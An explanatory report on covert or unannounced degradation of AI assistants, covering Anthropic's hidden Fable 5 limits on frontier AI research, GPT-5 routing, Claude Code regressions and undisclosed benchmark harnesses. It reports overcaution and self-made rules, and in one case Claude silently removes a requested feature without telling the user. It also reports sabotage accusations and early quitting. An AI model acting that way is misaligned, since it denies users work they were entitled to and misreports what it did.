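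Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few vetted partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen requests for risky topics. At launch on 9 June, if a user asked about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

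### The passage in the system card

Anthropic handled requests differently if they were about building the most advanced language models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the original card's examples of such work: pretraining pipelines (which train a model on its first and largest body of text), infrastructure for training on many machines at once, and the design of machine-learning chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less well, and the card said the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", so this was covert degradation.

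The card named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push it towards or away from some behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on, which the developer can switch on for only some requests.

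Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. As with AlphaStar's clicking speed, the average doesn't show this concentration. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and each sent as many requests as the average customer, then 0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. Companies that build language models probably send more requests than most, so the real percentage was probably lower. Even so, a few customers could have met the limit every day while nearly everyone else never did.

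Anthropic's terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. The company also wanted a technical barrier because some people would ignore the terms. In the revised card, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, but is unsure how serious this risk is.

### How users found out

Users learned of the limit by reading about it. Someone posted the card on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, at 4:58 p.m. on launch day, and a commenter in the thread, *System Card*, quoted the passage about the limit 52 minutes later. The blogger Jonathon Ready also found it in the card. The limit was easy to miss, since the card runs to 319 pages and, as The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out, the main announcement left it out. Launch coverage such as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos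 5* listed classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers), but none for AI research.

There is no sign that anyone noticed poor answers before the passage spread. The model had been public for only a few hours, and a mediocre answer to a hard engineering question looks like an ordinary failure, as a missed last-second shot by the Bulls did in NBA Jam. Once the passage spread, many people said confidently that the true rate must be far above 0.03%, but none of them had a way to measure it.

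A user could therefore look up that Anthropic weakened some answers, but could not tell whether it had weakened a particular one. AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder were in a similar position, except that they had chosen to take part. Fable 5's users had not agreed to the limit, and most would have had to open a very long document to learn that it existed.

### The critics and the case for secrecy

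The hidden limits drew fierce criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics saw them as a breach of the basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or tells the user it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". According to The Context, Ready argued that ordinary software now often includes AI models and that users cannot verify a hidden limit. A small company training a model for its own app could not rule out that a classifier had mistaken its work for a rival laboratory's.

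Other critics would have objected to the limit even if it had been visible. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the technology would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies talk about safety to justify monopoly. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect took the policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

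Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards only when it abandoned the practice. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. If a notice appears whenever a classifier flags a request, a user can reword the request until the notice goes away, learning a little more about where the boundary lies with each attempt. To compensate, the developer has to block a wide margin of harmless requests around the forbidden ones. An invisible safeguard gives no such feedback, so it can be narrower and disrupt fewer legitimate users.

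This is a real advantage, but publishing the limit had already reduced it. A rival laboratory that had read the card could send the same questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and compare the answers. That would be slower than watching for a notice, because answers vary in quality anyway, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it.

Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's reasoning about probing but still thinks the decision was badly wrong, because it ignored everyone who would worry without being affected. If secrecy keeps the limit to 0.03% of requests but people doubt the answers to 3%, Mowshowitz considers that much worse than a visible limit that affects 0.3%, because users who see a notice still get an answer from a good model and know where it came from. The percentages are guesses, but the argument holds as long as many more people suspect the limit than are affected by it. The confident claims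 about the true rate suggest that this was already happening in June.

In Anthropic's defence, Mowshowitz adds that every AI company suppresses some kinds of output in ways users can't see, usually through training. But a limit that comes from training is present whenever anyone uses the model, so outside testers can measure it. If a limit switches on only for certain requests, it may not affect public test scores, and a paying customer may get worse results than they would expect from those scores.

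### The reversal

On 10 June, Anthropic told WIRED and Fortune that it would make the safeguards visible. It apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have asked for an automatic fallback.

Anthropic apologized for hiding the limit, but not for the limit itself. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop refusing such requests altogether. Howard's objection about the balance of power still applies in full.

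Anthropic also rewrote the system card. A list of changes dated 11 June records that an earlier version described different safeguards, but the card no longer includes the original wording. It still includes a passage about the safeguards' effects on the model. Early prototypes of the hidden safeguards made Claude's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The version Anthropic launched did not increase these signs. In interviews, Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement, though it still had some concerns.

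The same card assesses the risk that Claude might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes the tension between this assessment and a safeguard designed to make Claude less useful for such research. Anthropic removed the original card's footnote on the alignment of models under the hidden safeguards as no longer relevant.

### What visible safeguards cost

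Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. It had already tuned the openly announced safeguards cautiously and expected them to affect just under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false alarms from the cybersecurity safeguards than at Fable 5's launch, although some harmless requests were still being blocked.

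Visible fallback also lowered some of Fable 5's test scores. Anthropic ran several tests on both versions of the model, so the effect shows up in the difference between them:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
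| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

On Terminal-Bench, the safeguards switched 20.9% of attempts to Opus 4.8 partway through. If both versions did equally well on the other attempts, the switched ones scored about 18 points lower (the 3.7-point overall gap ÷ 0.209) than they would have with Mythos 5. That loss is surprisingly large, since Opus 4.8 is only about five points behind on the whole test. Opus 4.8 may do especially badly on the flagged tasks, or switching models mid-task may hurt performance. With 445 attempts per model, part of the gap could also be due to chance.

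Outside testers had to decide how to handle requests that Fable 5 did not answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 did not. That score ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th.

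These losses come from visible fallback in general. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that most fallbacks in its tests came from science questions, and nobody has published the share that came from AI research. A fallback can also be visible without appearing in the answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they were scoring. They would have had no such log for the hidden limit.

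### What Claude's constitution says about weakened help

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from the model. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude can decline all or part of a task and need not always give its reasons, but it should be open about declining. The constitution treats a watered-down answer presented as a full one as a form of dishonesty. It also lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it does, but Claude should still tell their users what it can't help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere.

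Read literally, these rules bind Claude, not its developer. If Anthropic used a steering vector, Claude might have tried its best with reduced ability, in which case it deceived nobody itself. Prompt modification is harder to excuse because, if the added text told Claude to hold back, Claude would have had to break its own rule to obey.

Either method leaves the user in the same position. Someone who receives a weakened answer without notice doesn't know to seek help elsewhere, which the constitution's rule is meant to prevent. The hidden safeguards therefore defeated the rule's purpose even where they did not violate its wording. A visible fallback is consistent with both the purpose and the wording.

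### Fable 5.2 and limits set in training

On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced upgrades to both models and, this time, disclosed a limit on AI research. During training, the company had held back the skills that could most directly speed up AI development. In areas such as improving language model architecture and optimizing kernels (small programs that make a chip run a calculation efficiently), both new models perform at about the level of Opus 5.5, an earlier Claude model. Anthropic said that ordinary machine-learning research and programming were unaffected, and that it did not alter these abilities while the model was answering users. A few topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips, still trigger a visible fallback.

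The company had some grounds for its concern. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, days before the release, the evaluation group METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's own research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. But the same estimate supports Howard's complaint, since a tool that nearly doubles the speed of research gives a company a large commercial advantage if its competitors can't use it.

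Like the hidden safeguards, the training limit is a handicap, but it is the same for everyone who uses the model. Users can read about it in the announcement, though they see no notice when they ask for help with a kernel, and they may be unsure whether their work falls inside the restricted area. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), an article on a German AI site, argues that the boundary is blurred and that Anthropic can't rule out effects on work that users regard as ordinary machine learning.

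### The accusations of November

On 24 November, the start-up founder Pietro Schirano wrote on X that anyone who used Claude for AI research would find it trying to "sabotage the work at every stage". He had built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage" that passed Claude's work to models from other companies. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* that many people on Reddit described the same experience.

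Two users then made more detailed complaints. A developer known as Astropulse, who had been sceptical, compared a small model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one trained for 4,000 steps under Google's Gemini Neon. He said the comparison supported the accusation, and that Gemini had audited some of his other projects and found "active decisions" by Claude to slow his tools down. Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating service, complained that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' stated preferences about skin tone, and had deliberately spoiled a feature for estimating IQ.

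Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, replied on X that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). He acknowledged the hidden safeguards of June and the training limit in Fable 5.2. He thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. He said this also happened with Opus 5.5, which did not have the training limit, and asked people to send in their session IDs.

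### How good is the evidence?

Schirano said that Claude, when challenged, would admit "it was a mistake". Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that such an admission proves nothing, because a model will almost always apologize to an annoyed user, even for a good decision. An admission supports the accusation only if it is more likely when the accusation is true than when it is false. If Claude apologizes 95% of the time whether or not it has sabotaged something, an apology does not change the odds of sabotage. Breunig suggests that doubters pretend to be angry after a model has done good work and see how it responds.

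An audit by another company's model is slightly better evidence, because it examines the code rather than Claude's account of itself. But a model asked to look for sabotage may well report some, since almost any project contains choices that slow it down, and the code doesn't show whether those choices were deliberate. Astropulse could have made the audit more convincing by giving Gemini unlabelled projects by several models, including Gemini itself, and checking whether it still singled out Claude's.

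His training comparison has a similar weakness, because it involves one run by each model and the two may have chosen different settings for ordinary reasons. If Claude really did worse, that could reflect the training limit, a lack of skill or bad luck as easily as sabotage. Breunig says some benchmarks of AI development do place Fable 5.2 below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. One would expect a low score from a model whose developer had announced a limit on such skills, so it does not point to a second, secret limit.

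Breunig had not seen anyone publish a full trace (the complete record of a model's steps) or a repeatable experiment. His more ordinary explanation is that developers now build models to make decisions without stopping to ask, and a decision the user dislikes can look like sabotage. In his own experiments, Claude would respond to a passing remark by changing several variables before the next run without saying so. Models from other companies did the same, and written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. This is only one person's experience, but a hidden limit would not explain why rival models made the same mistake or why plain instructions helped.

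There may be another cause. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests described in Anthropic's own system card. A user who saw this could easily think Claude was secretly refusing to help.

Kozloski's complaint is the hardest to dismiss. He posted records that, if his description is accurate, show Claude agreeing to add a policy on race, removing it because of a rule it had made for itself, and not reporting the removal. The constitution tells Claude to decline such a task openly. "Overcaution" may explain the removal, and many people will sympathize with Claude's reluctance, but for the user, silently undoing the work has the same effect as covert degradation, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intended it. Kozloski was building a dating service, though, so his case does not show a limit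 on AI research.

Anthropic's denial is hard for outsiders to check, just as EA's denials about FIFA were, but they could test for a limit that depends on the topic. A researcher could write the same programming problem in two ways, once as part of a frontier language model and once with a neutral purpose, and send both versions to Fable 5.2 many times. Suppose the model normally succeeds 80% of the time and a hidden limit cuts this to 70%. About 290 attempts with each wording would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A limit set in training would probably lower the success rate for both wordings, so the researcher would also need to compare the results with an older model's. KIberblick knew of no independent investigation as of 28 November.

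### How far June explains the suspicion

The events of June shaped the accusations. Arbus complained that screenshots of the outdated system card were circulating again, and a reader who did not know about the reversal would have taken them for a confession. Breunig attributes the lack of trust among people who work on advanced AI largely to the June decision. Some users had also complained in the spring about unannounced changes to Claude Code. Mowshowitz had warned in June that after a hidden limit, people would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, and many people did suspect it five months later.

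But the June episode explains how people interpreted Claude's failures better than it explains the failures themselves. Silent changes, self-made rules and early quitting would have annoyed users of any model. People also had another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had announced a real limit on AI research two weeks before Schirano's post. Even without the hidden safeguards, some people would probably have connected that limit with their own bad results, though they would have had a weaker case for calling it secret because Anthropic had announced it.

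## Assistants that change model or effort without notice

Some of the users who accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 had already seen an assistant get worse while its name stayed the same. ChatGPT and Claude Code are services built around models, and the companies that run them can replace the model or change the software around it without changing the name in the menu.

### What can change under one name

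With model routing, a program reads each request and chooses which AI model answers it. It might send a spelling question to a fast, cheap model and a tax law question to a slower, more capable one. If the program underestimates a question's difficulty, or the company adjusts the program to save money, the user gets a weaker answer under the same product name.

A company can also keep the same model but lower its reasoning effort. In its preview system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI defines reasoning effort as the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem. More reasoning usually produces better answers, but it takes longer and uses more computing power. The card therefore shows results at several levels of effort, and the name "GPT-5.6" could refer to the model at any of them. OpenAI adds that it keeps revising its models, so its figures for older ones may differ slightly from earlier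 published figures.

The system prompt is text that the company puts before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Adding one sentence to it can change every answer. A model does not remember earlier messages, so the service resends the conversation each time and keeps a stored copy, called a cache, of the part it has already processed. A fault in the caching software can remove part of the conversation before the model receives it.

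An assistant's answers can get worse because of something the company chose, such as a routing rule, effort setting or system prompt, or because of an accident, such as a caching fault. In many cases, the company makes a change on purpose but doesn't foresee how it will affect the answers. Covert degradation occurs only when a company deliberately weakens the assistant and conceals it.

### GPT-5's router

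Goldman (2025) explains in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was a set of models with a router that chose among them. Many users assumed that it was a single model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the router as a fix for the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess". OpenAI had disclosed the design in its announcement, and the system card listed the variants, including a main model, a smaller and faster version, and several reasoning models. But ChatGPT did not at first show which variant had answered.

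OpenAI also removed the older models, including GPT-4o, which some people treated as a friend or therapist. Users complained that the change had disrupted their work routines and that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. These users relied mostly on impressions, and they were judging a new model, a new router and the loss of a model they liked at the same time.

Altman gave way within days and, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, brought back GPT-4o, raised paying users' limit to 3,000 reasoning requests a week, and said ChatGPT would start showing which model was in use. OpenAI also said it had fixed faults in the routing. A user who got a poor answer that first weekend therefore could not know whether the router had failed or had worked as designed and classed the question as easy.

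Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose laboratory studies routing, told Goldman that the router might sometimes split one question between models and combine their answers, leaving small contradictions in the result, but he could not confirm this. If he was right, a label naming one model would not fully describe a combined answer.

According to figures Altman gave shortly after the launch, the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. On average, it gave people more expensive answers than they had been choosing for themselves. This suggests that Platformer's columnist was wrong to assume that platforms push people towards the cheapest option whenever they can. Some subscribers could still have lost out, especially those who had always picked a reasoning model by hand.

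About four months later, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and those on its $5 plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. People had feared a move to the cheapest model in August, and it came when OpenAI removed the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes the removal as quiet. OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said slow reasoning answers had reduced the number of daily users, and the extra reasoning was also costly.

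### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025, ChatGPT began routing users' emotionally or legally sensitive messages to a separate, more cautious model, even if a paying user had selected another one. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater", and Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the rerouting off or easily tell when it happened.

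OpenAI had already written about its wider plans for responding to signs of distress. After the complaints, Nick Turley, an OpenAI executive, explained that the system dealt with "sensitive and emotional topics" and temporarily switched models for individual messages. The switching was deliberate policy, and Nield reports no concession on the main complaint, that adults could not keep the model they had chosen.

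There is a reasonable case for the switch, since a model designed for distress may help someone in a crisis more than the one they had selected, and that person may be in no state to compare models. But this gives little reason to hide the change. ChatGPT could have put the name of the answering model beside the message, as Altman had promised a month earlier and as Anthropic later did with Fable 5's visible fallback.

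Switching models for single messages also made the system hard to test. Neutral test questions would always go to the chosen model, so they wouldn't reveal the switching. A sensitive question might get a more careful answer, but the chosen model could also have answered more carefully because of the subject. Users couldn't check by sending the same message with switching on and off, because they had no setting to turn it off.

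When OpenAI withdrew the router, it also removed this protection for free users and those on the $5 plan. The company justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints about Claude Code had better evidence behind them. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes heavy users' complaints that Anthropic's programming tool was ignoring instructions, taking shortcuts and making more mistakes. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had kept detailed logs of her sessions. According to InfoQ (2026), she analysed 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of Claude's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are individual actions such as reading a file, editing one or running a command.

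Laurenzo found that in late February Claude read several files before changing anything, but by early March it started editing much sooner. It also stopped early more often and needed more correction. She linked this to shallower reasoning and concluded that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had lowered the default effort to "medium" in early March because users had complained that Claude was using too many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. He said Anthropic had told users in a pop-up, and a spokesperson pointed to the changelog, the list of updates. Cherny thought Laurenzo had probably misread some of her data. Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's full reasoning, so a log could contain less reasoning even if Claude had reasoned as much as before.

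Cherny's objection applies to the reasoning blocks but not to the tool calls. If Claude edits a file without first reading the ones around it, the log records it regardless of what the display shows. But the tool calls come from one person's logs, and if that person's work changed between February and March, Claude's habits might have changed with it.

Many people suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power, and OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough of it. Anthropic denied that its changes had anything to do with a shortage, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*. Axios also mentioned another possible explanation, that people get used to a tool that once seemed magical and start to notice its flaws.

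On about 23 April, Anthropic published its own account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Yes, including a small expected loss of quality |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to a session | The clearing was; its repetition on every turn was a bug |
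| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | The limits were; the loss of quality was not |

The bug in the second change repeatedly deleted Claude's reasoning for what it was doing. Suppose a programmer returns from a long lunch and Claude takes ten more turns to finish a job. Anthropic meant to delete the reasoning from before lunch once, so that at the tenth turn Claude would still have all its reasoning since then. Instead, the service deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn. Claude kept working but repeated itself and made odd choices.

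The third change was an instruction for Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. Two models each scored 3% lower on one test in a later, broader set.

Anthropic's staff were slow to find the causes because many of them did not use the public version of Claude Code. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning happened to suppress the caching bug in most sessions, so it did not show up in tests of the public version either. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline.

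Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. This only partly vindicates the users, because the decline Laurenzo reported began in late February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The earlier part of the decline may be explained by "adaptive thinking", a feature that came with Opus 4.6 in early February and let the model adjust how much it reasoned. Cherny had mentioned this feature, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes.

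Anthropic now called the lower effort setting "the wrong tradeoff", a phrase it would use again in June about Fable 5's hidden limits. It also wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." That is true of the models, but Anthropic had knowingly chosen a default that scored slightly lower on intelligence in its own tests. A dialog had announced the change, and Claude Code users could reverse it, though Nolan reports that some subscribers to Anthropic's other apps could not. Most users kept medium effort even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, so announcing the new default did not restore the earlier effort level for most people.

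Anthropic restored high effort as the default, set an even higher default for its newest model, and reset subscribers' usage limits. It promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the mini model

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to all users in early July 2026. Sol is the most capable of its three versions. *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that traffic reached about twice its earlier peak and that OpenAI had already changed how it ran Sol to improve efficiency. Tibo Sottiaux, of the team behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex, said that OpenAI would pass the savings on to subscribers as about 10% more use. In late July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described savings at every major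 layer of its systems.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI also lowered Sol's reasoning effort. If each subscriber's share of computing power stays the same, 10% more use means that the average request takes about 91% (1 ÷ 1.1) as much power as before. Better software could save that 9% without changing any answers, but OpenAI could also have saved it by making Sol reason 9% less. OpenAI presented the change as a gain in efficiency, but the size of the saving fits either explanation.

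In August, some subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was apparently using a different model from the one it named. In *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber wrote that ChatGPT claimed to be using GPT-5.6 while the data reaching the browser named a GPT-5.5 mini model. A user in another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, had noticed the same thing on the weekend of 22 August. This user had selected Sol with reasoning, and the answers were still labelled as Sol's.

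People who appear to be OpenAI staff promised to look into the matter. They later said that the team had "worked on improving this behaviour" and that OpenAI may temporarily limit access to some models because of an account's activity, even for paying subscribers. They gave no details of how accounts are checked, warned that the limits would not stop completely, and closed the thread.

OpenAI may have good reasons to restrict some accounts and, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5's safeguards, to stop people from probing its checks. But it could keep the checks secret and still name the right model. The reply did not explain why the label showed Sol, so the wrong name may have been a display fault rather than a decision to deceive.

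### How well users can detect a change

Users' impressions are more reliable for noticing a problem than for identifying its cause. Claude Code's users were right that something was wrong, though many blamed a weakened model or a shortage of computing power. GPT-5's users suspected a general move to cheaper models when the use of expensive ones was rising. Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

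Repeated benchmarks are more reliable, but detecting a small decline takes many attempts. Suppose Claude Code normally completes 80% of a set of tasks, and the length limits cut this to 77%. A user would need about 2,900 attempts before the change and 2,900 after it for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic withdrew the limits after four days, so the user would have had only that long to make the second set of attempts. Few people have results from before a change unless, like Laurenzo, they happen to keep their logs.

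To get around the missing records, a poster in the second OpenAI thread proposed running the same benchmark twice on one day, once in Codex with a subscription and once through the API, the paid connection that developers use for their own software. A gap could show that the subscription gives worse results, but it would not confirm, as the poster thought, that OpenAI had swapped the model. The cause could also be the effort setting, the system prompt or a bug. When Claude Code's answers got worse, for example, Anthropic's API was unaffected and the models were not at fault.

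Users also can't tell from response times alone whether a company has cut a model's reasoning, because faster software shortens them too. Suppose a model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 a second, which takes a minute. That time would fall to 40 seconds if new software raised the speed to 150 tokens a second, or if the company cut the reasoning to 4,000 tokens. Heavy traffic can hide either change by slowing responses, and in July OpenAI had both record traffic and new software. A count of the reasoning tokens would show which change the company had made.

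The model name in the network traffic is the strongest of these clues. ChatGPT's server sends the browser a field called "resolved_model_slug", which users can read with the browser's developer tools. When the label shows Sol and this field shows mini, users can see without statistics that OpenAI has made two conflicting statements. The field is accurate only if OpenAI fills it in correctly, and OpenAI could remove it at any time. It also does not show how much effort the model used. According to the poster who proposed the benchmark, Codex does not reveal such a name at all.

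None of these methods reveals a motive. Claude Code's caching bug made Claude forgetful and, Anthropic believes, also used up people's allowances faster. The bug prevented the service from reusing its cache, so Anthropic had to process more text, which makes it unlikely that the purpose was to save money. But outsiders could not see this until Anthropic explained it, and a subscriber could easily have thought the company was giving less and charging more. The lower effort setting did save computing power, but it also shortened waits that had made the program appear frozen. Even proof of the saving would not have shown that it was the purpose. Internal messages and test results could settle such a question, as they did in Papaya's case, but users don't have them.

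### What OpenAI's Model Spec covers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its published rulebook for its models, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and transparency require a model to tell the truth about its own knowledge, actions and uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

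These rules apply only to the model. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the Spec describes "how we want our models to behave", and OpenAI's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) called it a framework for model behaviour. The rules don't cover a router, a cache or a label on the screen, so a mini model that answers honestly and as well as it can follows the Spec even when the label beside its answer names Sol. Anthropic's constitution, which binds Claude and not its developer, has the same gap.

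One passage in the previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), does bind the company. In it, OpenAI promised users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and more transparency "when we further adapt model behavior in significant ways", giving system messages and local laws as examples. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the principles containing this promise had not changed.

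A system prompt that made ChatGPT noticeably worse would fall under that promise. Replacing Sol with a mini model is less clearly covered, because OpenAI would be switching models without adapting the behaviour of either. Users would see a significant change in both cases, so a generous reading would include the switch. But OpenAI stresses changes that could affect people's fundamental rights, which suggests it was thinking more about what models may say than how capable they are. It also does not specify when or where it will inform users, so a general help page might be enough.

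OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 edition that users may not know about system messages, or how much of a long conversation the model can still read after ChatGPT has shortened it. It also explains that it hides its models' full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Users therefore lack the most direct way to check whether a model has started to reason less.

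## Undisclosed scaffolding behind AI results

ChatGPT's users can't see all the software behind an answer, and readers of AI test results have a similar problem. A published score usually carries a model's name, but the model often had help from scaffolding, the software around it, which testers also call a harness. Nearly everyone who gives a model a long task uses scaffolding, so using it isn't cheating. It becomes a problem when readers credit the model with what the software contributed. Similarly, AlphaStar's first wins came partly from a view of the map that no human player had.

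### Two models playing Pokémon

In early 2025, Anthropic began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player explores towns and caves and collects eight badges. In *Claude Plays Pokemon*, michaelyliu6 points out that Claude earned the third badge although nobody had trained it to play. A developer named Joel then started a similar stream with Google's Gemini, which soon got further. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put Gemini's run at about 68,000 actions and Claude's at about 215,000, so Gemini seemed more successful and more efficient.

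However, the two models had different information and tools. Both received screenshots with extra information laid over them, but Gemini's had more detailed text labels. Gemini also received a text map that filled in as it explored. Claude had an automatic navigation tool, which Gemini lacked. According to the developer's FAQ, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Gemini chose its own destinations and then either plotted a path or used a second copy of Gemini to find one.

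The labels and the map mattered because both models were bad at reading Pokémon's screens. Suppose a route takes 20 moves, and the model must read one square correctly for each move. A model that reads each square correctly 90% of the time completes the route on 12% of its attempts (0.9²⁰). If a text map raises its accuracy to 99%, it completes the route on 82%. The model reasons no better than before, but viewers see it walk into walls less often.

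Nobody hid these differences. Joel asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark and wrote that "you can't really make direct comparisons". He also disclosed that he had told Gemini it had to talk to one character twice to get a key, because of a bug in the game, which was the closest he came to giving it a hint. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads product for Google's AI Studio, mentioned the different harness when he posted about Gemini's progress. But a badge count is easier to repeat than a list of tools, so many people compared only the badges.

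The setups also changed over time. Joel improved Gemini's harness while viewers watched, and wrote that Claude's had gone through similar refinements before its stream began. michaelyliu6 warns that Claude's tools appear to have changed after the first stream too. So viewers can't tell whether a model that speeds up halfway through a game has learned something or been given a new tool.

One remedy is to run several models in the same harness. The anonymously written *Research Notes* did this with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, starting from a basic scaffold by David Hershey of Anthropic. But a harness built around one model may suit that model best. Another remedy is to remove the aids. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a later game, Pokémon FireRed, with a harness that gave it only vision.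 That result is better evidence of the model's ability, because no other software was reading the screen for it.

### The Llama 4 that people could not download

A test can also mislead when the developer enters one model and releases another. LMArena is a site that ranks models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second there, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many users assumed it was the public release until they noticed that the public Maverick lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style.

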